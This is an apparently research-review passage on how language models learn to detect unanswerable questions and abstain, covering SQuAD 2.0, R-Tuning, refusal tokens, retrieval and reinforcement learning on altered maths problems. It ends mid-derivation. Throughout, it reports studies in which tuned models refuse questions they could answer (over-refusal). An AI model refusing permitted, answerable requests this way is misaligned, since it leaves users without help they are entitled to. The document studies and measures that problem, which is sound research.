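*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, divides the task into detecting whether a question is answerable and finding the answer. Most systems of that period did both at once. They gave a score sᵢ to each stretch of text that could be the answer, and another score z to "no answer". The probability of abstaining was then

P(no answer) = e^z / (e^z + Σᵢ e^sᵢ)

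Training raises z on unanswerable questions and the score of the correct answer span on answerable ones. The score z plays the same role as the extra class in outlier exposure, except that the negative examples here are questions about the same passages as the answerable ones.

Rajpurkar and colleagues made each system abstain when its predicted probability that a question was unanswerable exceeded a threshold. They used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable output, possibly because a third of the training questions are unanswerable but half of the test questions are. If nothing else differs, the odds that a given question is unanswerable double between training and testing, so a one-in-three chance in training becomes an even chance in the test.

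Other systems separate deciding whether a question is answerable from finding the answer. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) describes two such designs. One first predicts whether the passage contains an answer, and the other extracts an answer and passes it to a separately trained verifier. A model that generates text needs no special output for unanswerable questions, because developers can train it to write "unanswerable" or "I cannot answer".

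Researchers also automated the crowdworkers' job of writing unanswerable questions. *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) used 20,240 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, in which the right answer to an answerable question was the plausible wrong answer to an unanswerable one. In one pair, the questions are what organization runs the public schools in Victoria and what organization runs waste management there. The passage names the education department, which is right only for the schools. The researchers trained a network to turn the answerable questions into the unanswerable ones, then used it to write 69,090 new unanswerable questions. Adding these to the training data raised the F1 score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 77.4 to 79.3. Adding questions borrowed from other articles raised it by only 0.4 points.

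Human raters judged only 65% of a sample of the generated questions to be unanswerable, compared with 95% of those written by people, so about a third of the generated questions would have taught the model to abstain when it could answer. Zhu and colleagues finished by training on the original data alone, which may have limited the damage. The network also made 54% of its questions by inserting a negation, as in "What organization never runs the public schools in Victoria?", while people did this for 32% of theirs. A model could therefore learn to treat "never" as a sign that a question has no answer.

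### What the question alone gives away

A surface-only classifier, such as the word-count classifier described earlier, can reveal such cues because it cannot check whether the passage contains the needed fact. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained one that was given only the question. The table compares the percentage of questions it correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable with the results of always choosing the most common label and of a full system that uses both question and passage.

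| Dataset | Most common label | Question only | Question and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA consists of questions from people who wanted to know the answer. In both datasets, people wrote the questions before anyone looked for a passage, so they couldn't copy words from it. Answerable and unanswerable questions can still differ in wording, however.

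Asai and Choi were surprised that the question-only classifier reached only 63% on SQuAD 2.0, and suggest that the crowdworkers succeeded in imitating answerable questions. However, the classifier beat always guessing the most common label by 12 to 14 percentage points on all three datasets, so the crowdworkers' questions contain cues too.

A question-only classifier can be right without using a surface cue, because some questions lack enough information to be answered from any passage. One Google search about genetic variation, for example, includes the phrase "which of the following" but doesn't list the options. Asai and Choi inspected 50 searches that both the question-only classifier and the full system had classified correctly. Of these, 32% were too vague or weren't valid questions, and 13% contained telltale words such as "the following". Another 14% required complex reasoning, such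 as listing the top ten air defense systems in the world. Annotators often marked those as unanswerable because no single paragraph covered them. This last pattern is a surface cue, since a different passage might contain the whole list.

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 and then removed words from the test questions. The model scored 75.6 on complete questions. With no question at all, it scored 49.5, close to the 50.1 that a program would get by always abstaining, which is the right response to a blank question. But when the model saw only the first word, such as "Who", its score fell to 22.8. Half the test questions are unanswerable even when complete, so the model must have answered more than half of those to score that low. It had trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, but all of them were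 complete sentences.

### How much of the passage do they check?

The strongest evidence in favor of SQuAD 2.0 is that accuracy rises from 63% with the question alone to 94% with the passage added (see the table above). A system that reached 94% must have compared the question with the passage. On the other two datasets, adding the passage improved accuracy by only about 10 points.

Training on these questions also teaches more than training on random passages. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) trained the language model T5-XL on Google searches paired with either the right passage or a random one. The test used passages that ChatGPT wrote to discuss a question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, ChatGPT praised the actor's performance without naming him. The table shows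 how often the model abstained.

| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer in another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

The first model had apparently learned to abstain when the passage was unrelated to the question. Unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 removed that cue, since they are always about the passage's topic. But every question in this test was unanswerable, and Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report how often the second model refused to answer when the passage contained the answer.

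Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, measured how training on unanswerable questions affects performance on answerable ones. They trained three language models on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, then inserted a distracting sentence into each test passage. For example, one question asks which body of water lies to the east, and the inserted sentence names one to the west. The table shows F1 scores with and without the inserted sentence. The last column shows scores when the models were blocked from abstaining.

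| Model | Trained on original SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Even without distractors, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 6 to 10 points lower on answerable questions. The difference disappeared when the models were not allowed to abstain, so it came from false refusals rather than a weaker ability to find answers.

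Distractors fooled the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 less often but frequently made them abstain. When distractors were added, RoBERTa trained on the original SQuAD switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on 8.0%, but it switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on another 20.5%. When abstaining wasn't allowed, all three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 still resisted the distractors better than those trained on the original. They also did better on five other datasets with distractors, averaging 42.3 compared with 39.3. The models had learned to avoid answering from a sentence that nearly matched the question, but they didn't always find the sentence that answered it.

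A second kind of added sentence showed this weakness more clearly. In one example, the question was what choice is typically left independent, and the passage's answer was the encoding. Tran and colleagues added a sentence stating that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The original answer was still in the passage, but across the test, F1 scores fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38–45% of the questions, the models switched from a right answer to "unanswerable". Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge answerability from that sentence alone. This would often work on SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers typically wrote unanswerable questions by changing a detail from the passage.

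### Contradictions and missing facts

Many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 conflict with the passage instead of asking for something it leaves out. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) sorted the questions marked unanswerable for 50 passages from each dataset. In QuAC, the person asking could not see the article. The table shows the main types.

| Type of question | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
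|---|---|---|
| Jumbles or invents names and terms | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| Assumes something the passage contradicts | 21.3% | 0% |
| Asks for the opposite of what the passage states | 16.1% | 0% |
| Asks about something the passage mentions but isn't about | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Asks for a fact the passage could have included but didn't | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

The fifth type is the closest to the sprint problem with its length deleted. It makes up about a sixth of the sample from SQuAD 2.0 but most of the sample from QuAC. Rajpurkar and colleagues used different categories for their sample of 100 questions, but also found that most had a swapped name, an antonym, a negation or a similar conflict with the passage. In the remaining 24%, the passage didn't imply an answer.

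A model can learn to detect contradictions without learning to notice that a fact is missing. Sulem and colleagues tested this with short sentences about events. For example, a model is given "He was arrested for his crimes" and asked when the arrest happened, which the sentence doesn't say. In a harder version, the sentence contains a tempting wrong answer, such as the date of another event. BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions, but on only 28.5% of the easy new ones and 20.8% of the hard ones.

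Next, they trained BERT-large on MNLI's sentence pairs before training it on SQuAD 2.0. Besides "implies" and "contradicts", MNLI has the label "neither" for pairs where the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. In another run, they merged "neither" with "implies", so the model only learned to separate contradictions from everything else.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | New, no tempting answer | New, tempting answer | New, answerable |
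|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.4 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 62.4 |
| MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 71.7 |
| MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.1 | 47.2 | 26.0 | 78.1 |

All three versions did about equally well on SQuAD 2.0. On the new questions, the model that had learned "neither" as a separate label abstained far more often than the one that had learned only about contradictions. It also answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 alone, so it wasn't simply abstaining more often on every kind of question. This fits Yatskar's count, because a model that recognizes contradictions can do well on SQuAD 2.0 without learning much about absent facts.

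The new questions also come with single sentences as context instead of paragraphs, and some are awkwardly worded, such as "Where is the loss?" for a lost election. These differences probably caused some of the drop, since scores on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 on SQuAD 2.0 to 62.4.

### Moving between datasets

Models trained on one dataset with unanswerable questions generally do badly on another. Yatskar trained the same system on different datasets and tested it on SQuAD 2.0. It scored 70.5 after training on SQuAD 2.0 itself, 38.1 after training on CoQA, which has very few unanswerable questions, and 25.4 after training on QuAC. Always abstaining would have scored about 50. Training on another dataset before the target dataset still helped, and the best choice of first dataset raised the score by about 2 points on average.

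Sen and Saffari found smaller but similar drops with BERT-base. They included unanswerable questions in all five datasets. Models trained on each of the other four datasets scored between 39.4 and 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0, so the best did only slightly better than a program that always abstains. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 48.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 73.5 for a model trained on Natural Questions itself. These scores combine finding answers with knowing when to abstain, so they don't show which of the two skills failed to transfer.

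Word overlap between the question and the passage was one cue that worked across the datasets. More of the five models recognized an unanswerable question when it shared few words with the passage, and more answered an answerable question correctly when it shared many. Overlap is a reasonable guide when a search engine returns an irrelevant page, but it doesn't help when a passage on the right subject lacks one fact.

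### Unanswerable questions about images

The systems above are small by current standards, but fine-tuning larger models produces similar gaps. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, trained models that answer multiple-choice questions about images to recognize three kinds of flawed question:

- The list of options lacks the right answer.
- The options don't fit the question, such as a list of animals for a question about a color.
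- The question doesn't fit the image.

Their method uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors and give matching ones similar vectors. For each option i, they multiply the image vector v by the vector tᵢ of the question and option, entry by entry:

uᵢ = v ⊙ tᵢ

The method keeps the entries of uᵢ separate because they carry more information than their sum, which is CLIP's usual similarity score. A single trained layer converts the products for all the options into one extra input for the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The training data are 699 pairs, each with one normal and one flawed question, and the target reply to a flawed question is "I cannot answer."

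To measure transfer, Vardi and colleagues trained the layer on one kind of flaw at a time. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 then abstained. An abstention counts only if the model abstained under every ordering of the options.

| Flaw used in training | Right answer missing | Options don't fit | Image doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| Right answer missing | 87.4% | 71.2% | 53.9% |
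| Options don't fit | 48.7% | 92.8% | 62.9% |
| Image doesn't fit | 23.1% | 51.7% | 88.2% |
| All three | 67.7% | 90.6% | 82.6% |

Each version did best on the flaw it had trained on and improved less on the others. Transfer was weakest when a model trained on unsuitable images was tested on questions whose options didn't include the right answer. It answered the normal question correctly and abstained on the flawed one in only 9.3% of pairs. Checking whether the question suits the image doesn't reveal that all the options are wrong. Transfer worked better in the opposite direction, possibly because a model that compares each option with the image will also find no match when the image is wrong.

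Much of the improvement didn't depend on CLIP. When Vardi and colleagues replaced its output with the same signal for every question and trained on all three flaws, the model still got both questions right in 45.3% of pairs, compared with 51.2% for the full method and 4.9% before training. They suggest that the training prompts the model to use information it already has about whether image and text match.

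They also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself, on 650 pairs of open-ended questions from a dataset called TDIUC. InternVL3-8B, a newer model, then abstained on 99.8% of the unanswerable questions in TDIUC's test set. On RGQA, a dataset with different unanswerable questions, it abstained on 61.7%, up from 14.8% before any training. Some of RGQA's questions are normal ones with a small edit, such as "Where are the pink clothes?" instead of "Where are the clothes?" when the picture shows no pink clothes. The training therefore partly carried over to RGQA, and the model's accuracy on that dataset's answerable questions fell only from 69.8% to 67.1%. But a developer who tested the model only on TDIUC would have overestimated how reliably it abstains on other kinds of unanswerable questions.

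The gap was larger still when the flaws were subtle. Another benchmark, TUBench, edits questions so that they still concern the image but have no definite answer, sometimes because information is missing. InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, got both questions right in 71.6% of pairs with the three obvious flaws, but in only 1.2% of TUBench's pairs about natural photos. Adding the CLIP signal without fine-tuning the language model raised this to 20.0%. The format may have contributed to the gap, since these TUBench questions were yes-or-no questions converted to multiple choice.

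## What does training models to say "I don't know" (refusal tuning) teach?

The labels in SQuAD 2.0 depend on what the passage says. In refusal tuning, they depend on what the model gets wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe the best-known version, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare each reply with the correct answer.
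3. Write a new training text containing the question, the correct answer and a prompt asking whether the model is sure. End it with "I am sure" if the model's reply was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these texts, counting only the answer and the statement of certainty in the loss.

In one variant, a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the correct answer to every question the model got wrong. Later methods usually use "I don't know" instead. Another variant, which needs no answer key, samples ten replies to each question, calculates their entropy, and adds "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose replies have the highest entropy.

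Zhang and colleagues trained three models on half the subjects in two collections, ParaRel (short factual questions) and MMLU, and tested them on both halves. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. On new subjects, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, and 77.4 and 67.4 on MMLU. Models trained on five datasets together also did better on an unseen sixth. The researchers concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another.

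After training with the variant that replaces answers, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 30% of the questions on new ParaRel subjects and got 76% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 42% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were therefore lower with the variant (7% instead of 58%), but so were right answers (23% instead of 42%).

### Not knowing and not being told

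These labels record whether the model knew the answer, not whether the input contained enough information to determine it. If a model gets the complete sprint problem wrong, the training target becomes "I don't know". The version without the sprint length would get the same target, since no answer to it could count as correct. But the model needs to calculate better in the first case and ask the user for the sprint length in the second.

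R-Tuning can even label an insufficient input "I am sure". In FEVER, one of the five datasets, the model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information. If the evidence is insufficient and the model answers that it is, the answer is correct, so R-Tuning adds that label.

The replacement phrases blur the distinction further. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a tuned model replied that it is not known. He was born in Miami, but the reply suggests that nobody knows this, rather than that the model lacks the information.

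If developers keep every question and replace the failures with "I don't know", a perfectly fitted model would output

P("I don't know" | x) = P(the original model answers wrongly | x)

for questions that look like x. A missing fact affects this only by making a wrong answer more likely. Training sets made up of complete questions teach the model to predict errors from other features, such as an obscure name or a difficult subject. The damaged sprint problem has neither.

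Zhang and colleagues tested their models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The R-Tuned models refused 87–99% of them, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these questions mostly contain false assumptions or invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. An invented name is unfamiliar to any model, so a model can refuse such a question without noticing that a fact is missing.

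The researchers also used only the unanswerable questions from these sets, so the test could not show whether a model refuses too readily. The models trained with replaced answers refused at least 97% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused 52–98% of the answerable ones on new ParaRel and MMLU subjects. Many of those refusals were sensible because the models would have answered wrongly, but a general reluctance to answer unfamiliar questions could still explain much of the result. Kamiński and colleagues point out that different kinds of unanswerable question need not share an internal signal, even though a model should decline to answer all of them.

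Researchers have since applied refusal tuning to models that process images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) first fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" and then trains it to prefer honest refusals to invented answers. High refusal rates can be misleading here too. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), further training raised refusals to nearly 100% on questions that could not be answered from the image, but in some replies the model both refused and attempted an answer. Changing the instructions also changed how often models refused, even with the same images and questions.

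### Why tuned models refuse too much

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied why refusal tuning makes models refuse questions they could have answered. They report that refusal tuning cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. They attribute the unnecessary refusals to two kinds of conflict in the training labels.

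One problem with refusal tuning is that similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose ten questions look alike to a model, which answers four correctly and six wrongly. The six are labeled "I don't know", so the model learns to give that reply a 60% probability for each of the ten. If it always gives the most probable reply, it refuses all ten, including the four it knew. Zhu and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of the questions and found that many labeled "I don't know" had a near neighbor labeled with an ordinary answer.

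The other conflict arises because the model changes during tuning while its labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions that it answered correctly and confidently, then checked the rest. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. That figure includes tiny increases, so the model may still have got many of those questions wrong. On TriviaQA, where they counted correct answers among ten samples, only 12–22.5% improved.

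Their remedy uses this trial run to choose the training data:

1. Discard questions that the model got wrong at first but did better on after the trial run.
2. From the questions it got right, keep those with the most consistent or confident answers.
3. From the remaining failures, keep those with the least consistent or confident answers, and label them "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the original model on this selection.

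The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Nearly all the other responses are refusals. The training data came from MMLU and TriviaQA.

| Test | Before tuning | Ordinary refusal tuning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 right, 33.1 wrong | 63.9 right, 21.6 wrong | 53.3 right, 9.6 wrong |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 right, 19.5 wrong | 79.4 right, 16.2 wrong | 74.1 right, 12.7 wrong |
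| TriviaQA | 66.8 right, 33.2 wrong | 45.4 right, 13.2 wrong | 43.5 right, 10.9 wrong |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 right, 59.7 wrong | 17.2 right, 25.6 wrong | 19.0 right, 27.5 wrong |

The remedy reduced both errors and right answers on three of the four tests, and on all four with Llama 2. It therefore seldom recovers the lost answers, although it may offer a better balance between errors and refusals.

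Zhu and colleagues measure that balance with a score that works out as

right answers − wrong answers × (original right answers / original wrong answers)

On MMLU, Llama 3 originally gave two right answers for every wrong one, so each error cancels two right answers in the score. The remedy raises that score from 20.4 to 34.0. With one point for a right answer and none for a refusal, the remedy would score higher on MMLU only if a wrong answer lost more than about 0.9 points.

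The selection also gives less weight to mistakes that the model makes consistently. These mistakes matter when a fact is missing, because a model can settle firmly on an invented answer, as GPT-4o mini did with the Asian Football Confederation.

Conflicting labels can also cause too few refusals. In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to decline tasks that a text-only model cannot do, such as dusting a bookshelf. They identified about 7.5% of the instructions in an ordinary training set as impossible for the model. When they replaced the responses to those instructions with refusals, the refusal rate on a separate set of impossible tasks rose from 13% to 73.5%. When they instead kept the original responses and added new impossible tasks with refusals, the rate reached only 17.5%. Training data that includes incomplete problems with invented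 answers could undermine refusal training in the same way.

However, relabelling made the model less helpful. Its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 55% to 44%. The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost general ability when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, but not when they learned these in the reverse order.

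### Setting the refusal rate after training

After refusal tuning, changing how cautious a model is normally requires new training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which adjusts training data to what a model already knows, notes that its models have no confidence threshold to change afterwards.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) start every training response with a special token that means either "refuse" or "respond". When the trained model is used, the system inserts the refusal token if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and the model then usually writes a refusal. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without further training.

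They tested the method on CoCoNot, a dataset with five types of requests that a model should refuse, including incomplete and unsafe ones. It also has contrast requests, which look similar but should be answered. The table shows refusal rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Training | Incomplete requests | Contrast requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 37.7% | 1.3% |
| Plus about 10,000 refusals | 92.4% | 31.8% |
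| Plus about 1,000 answered contrast requests | 86.6% | 18.2% |
| Plus refusal tokens | 90.7% | 13.3% |
| The same model with a threshold of 0.1 | 95.0% | 22.8% |

Adding the tokens to training improved both figures, but lowering the threshold increased both correct and false refusals. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks requests, so it cannot correct a ranking based on surface cues. A separate token for each category gives finer control. By changing the thresholds for two categories, Jain and colleagues raised refusals of questions with no definite answer from 86% to 94%, while false refusals stayed at about 12%.

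Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that refusing is a general skill. They trained a model to refuse only questions about events after its training data ended or questions with an unclear date. Refusals of TriviaQA questions rose from about 0% to 15%, and refusals of other CoCoNot requests, which the model should refuse, rose from about 40% to 50%. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions about dated events prevented both increases. The model had probably become more inclined to refuse in general, rather than better at recognizing other requests it should refuse.

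### Does refusal depend on the documents?

A model that answers from retrieved documents should refuse less often when they contain the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* Some of the documents were irrelevant, meaning that they resembled the question but did not help answer it. The researchers tried R-Tuning, which trained the model on questions without documents, and also fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. The table shows how often each version refused.

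| Fine-tuning | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 36% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19% | 72% | 7% |
| With irrelevant documents | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| With relevant documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before R-Tuning, replacing one irrelevant document with a relevant one cut the model's refusal rate from 36% to 0%. After R-Tuning, the same change cut it from 72% to 7%, so refusals clearly depended on the documents both before and after tuning. R-Tuning mainly made the model refuse more often in all three conditions. It also made the model slightly worse at using relevant documents.

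Among questions that Qwen2.5 could answer from memory, the R-Tuned version refused 10.5% without documents and 68% with ten irrelevant ones, although irrelevant documents shouldn't stop a model from giving an answer it remembers. The published rates imply that, with those ten documents, it refused about 76% of the questions it could not answer from memory, so whether it could answer made little difference to whether it refused.

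Fine-tuning with irrelevant documents helped with this. The training target was the correct answer if the model knew it and a refusal otherwise. When given ten irrelevant documents, this version refused 27% of the questions it could answer from memory and about 58% of the others. But it also refused 23% of all questions when a relevant document was present. The version trained with relevant documents always had the correct answer as its target, and it never refused. Neither kind of training required the model to check whether the documents contained the answer, because the documents never contained it in the first version's training and always contained it in the second's.

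An older experiment came closer to the desired behavior. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that were correct as the training target. They added a small output layer for the estimate and fine-tuned it with the rest of the model on questions without any source text.

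For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Adding relevant articles also raised the average estimate across TriviaQA, especially when the articles were short. The question stayed the same in each comparison, so its wording cannot explain the rise.

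The estimate also responded to hints on GSM8K maths problems, which were not in its training data. Longer portions of a correct solution generally raised it further. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did. Hints taken from other problems lowered it, so the estimate probably does not simply rise with the amount of text. However, Kadavath and colleagues did not report a test with articles on the right subject that lacked the answer, so part of the rise on TriviaQA may be due to the article's subject rather than the answer it contained.

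The estimate may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's estimate averaged only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. The estimates also worked less well on new tasks. On a measure of how well they separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, they fell from 0.86 on TriviaQA to 0.62 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance.

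*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested more recent models on 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the retrieved documents were written. One question asks how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the documents list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. A model passes if it admits it lacks the information and fails if it says copper armor doesn't exist.

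Retrieving documents raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In 33 of them, the model also attempted more of the answerable questions, so it wasn't just refusing more often. By contrast, three models trained specifically to abstain did so correctly more often than their original versions but attempted fewer answerable questions. Reinforcement learning had rewarded one of them, *Abstain-R1* (2026), for abstaining and identifying what was missing.

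Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model, had the largest gain in correct abstention of the three, from 35.7% to 89.3%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, even though the search had found the passage with the answer for 91% of them.

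## Can reinforcement learning teach models to stop when a premise is missing?

Unlike refusal tuning, reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning on maths and code, where a program can check the result. It could also help with missing premises, because a reasoning model works through a problem before it replies and may notice that a premise is missing. But the model will learn to act on that discovery only if doing so raises its score.

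### Adding unanswerable problems to maths training

Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths can nearly eliminate refusals, as Shi, Zhao and Song found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, giving one point for a right answer and none for any other response. In each prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or less.

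The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave one point for refusing those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the new versions and could choose among five kinds of change:

- Delete a needed fact. Suzanne's parents donate $10 for the first kilometer of her race and double the amount for each further one, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
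- Make a fact vague, so that Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- Add an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something the problem doesn't mention, such as how many marbles Johnson has when only Brittany, Alex and Jamy have any.
- Delete the question itself.

As with the contradictions in SQuAD 2.0, a model can reject the question about the machine with 0 minutes without checking whether a fact is missing. Shi and colleagues don't report results for each kind of change.

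They did try to avoid obvious cues by telling o3-mini not to use words such as "unspecified" or "missing". They also told it to try solving each new version and change it again if it still had an answer, and they let it decline to alter a problem. Two of the researchers then reviewed 300 random samples from o3-mini and GPT-4o. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's versions to be properly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's, so the team used o3-mini. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a competition problem still has a single answer. About one in eight of the altered training problems probably taught the models to refuse wrongly, but all 246 test problems passed a human check.

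The table compares ordinary training with training that included the altered problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% |
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
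| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| Accuracy, 2023 competition problems | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused almost none of the unanswerable maths problems. Raising the share of altered problems in its training to 30% increased its average refusal rate to about 90%.

### Do the models check the problem?

Shi and colleagues argue that the rise on factual questions shows the models "are not simply learning surface-level heuristics". But all 1,032 questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Including equal numbers of answerable questions from the same dataset would still have left some doubt, because word counts alone can largely separate the two kinds. The unanswerable questions also have no known answer, which is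 different from lacking a premise.

The maths results are better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K, which a model that refused indiscriminately couldn't do. But the two sets of problems come from different collections, so their wording could also differ. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the original versions of the altered competition problems, which would be a fairer comparison.

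One of their examples shows how a model can refuse correctly for a partly wrong reason. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version doesn't say where the numbers start. After ordinary training, the model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with altered problems, it answered "I don't know" on the grounds that the first number and the length of the list were both unknown.

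The model wrongly added that infinitely many combinations would fit. Only four do, and the erased number is 7, 21, 37 or 40. The original problem also doesn't state the length of the list, but it still has a single answer because the numbers must be whole. A model that only counted unknowns could therefore refuse to answer some complete problems.

The refusals may also depend on an instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a mixture that included the same kind of altered problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B's refusals of altered competition problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. In a separate experiment, only half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all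 the test prompts, the score on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This result shows that the model had not learned to refuse without the instruction, but it doesn't prove that the model had stopped detecting the gaps. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces, and without the instruction it may almost never have said "I don't know" during training, leaving almost nothing to reward. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt. That is easy for a developer to do, but high refusal rates measured with such an instruction, including those of Shi and colleagues, may not hold without it.

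The scoring may also limit what the models learn to say. Shi and colleagues accepted only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal, so a final answer that named the missing number would have earned no reward, although it would help the user more.

### When does refusing pay?

The reward that Shi and colleagues used favors refusing hard problems even when there is little reason to think that anything is missing. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can tell about it, and let p be the probability that the model would solve it if it is answerable. The expected rewards are:

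- answering: (1 − u)p
- refusing: u

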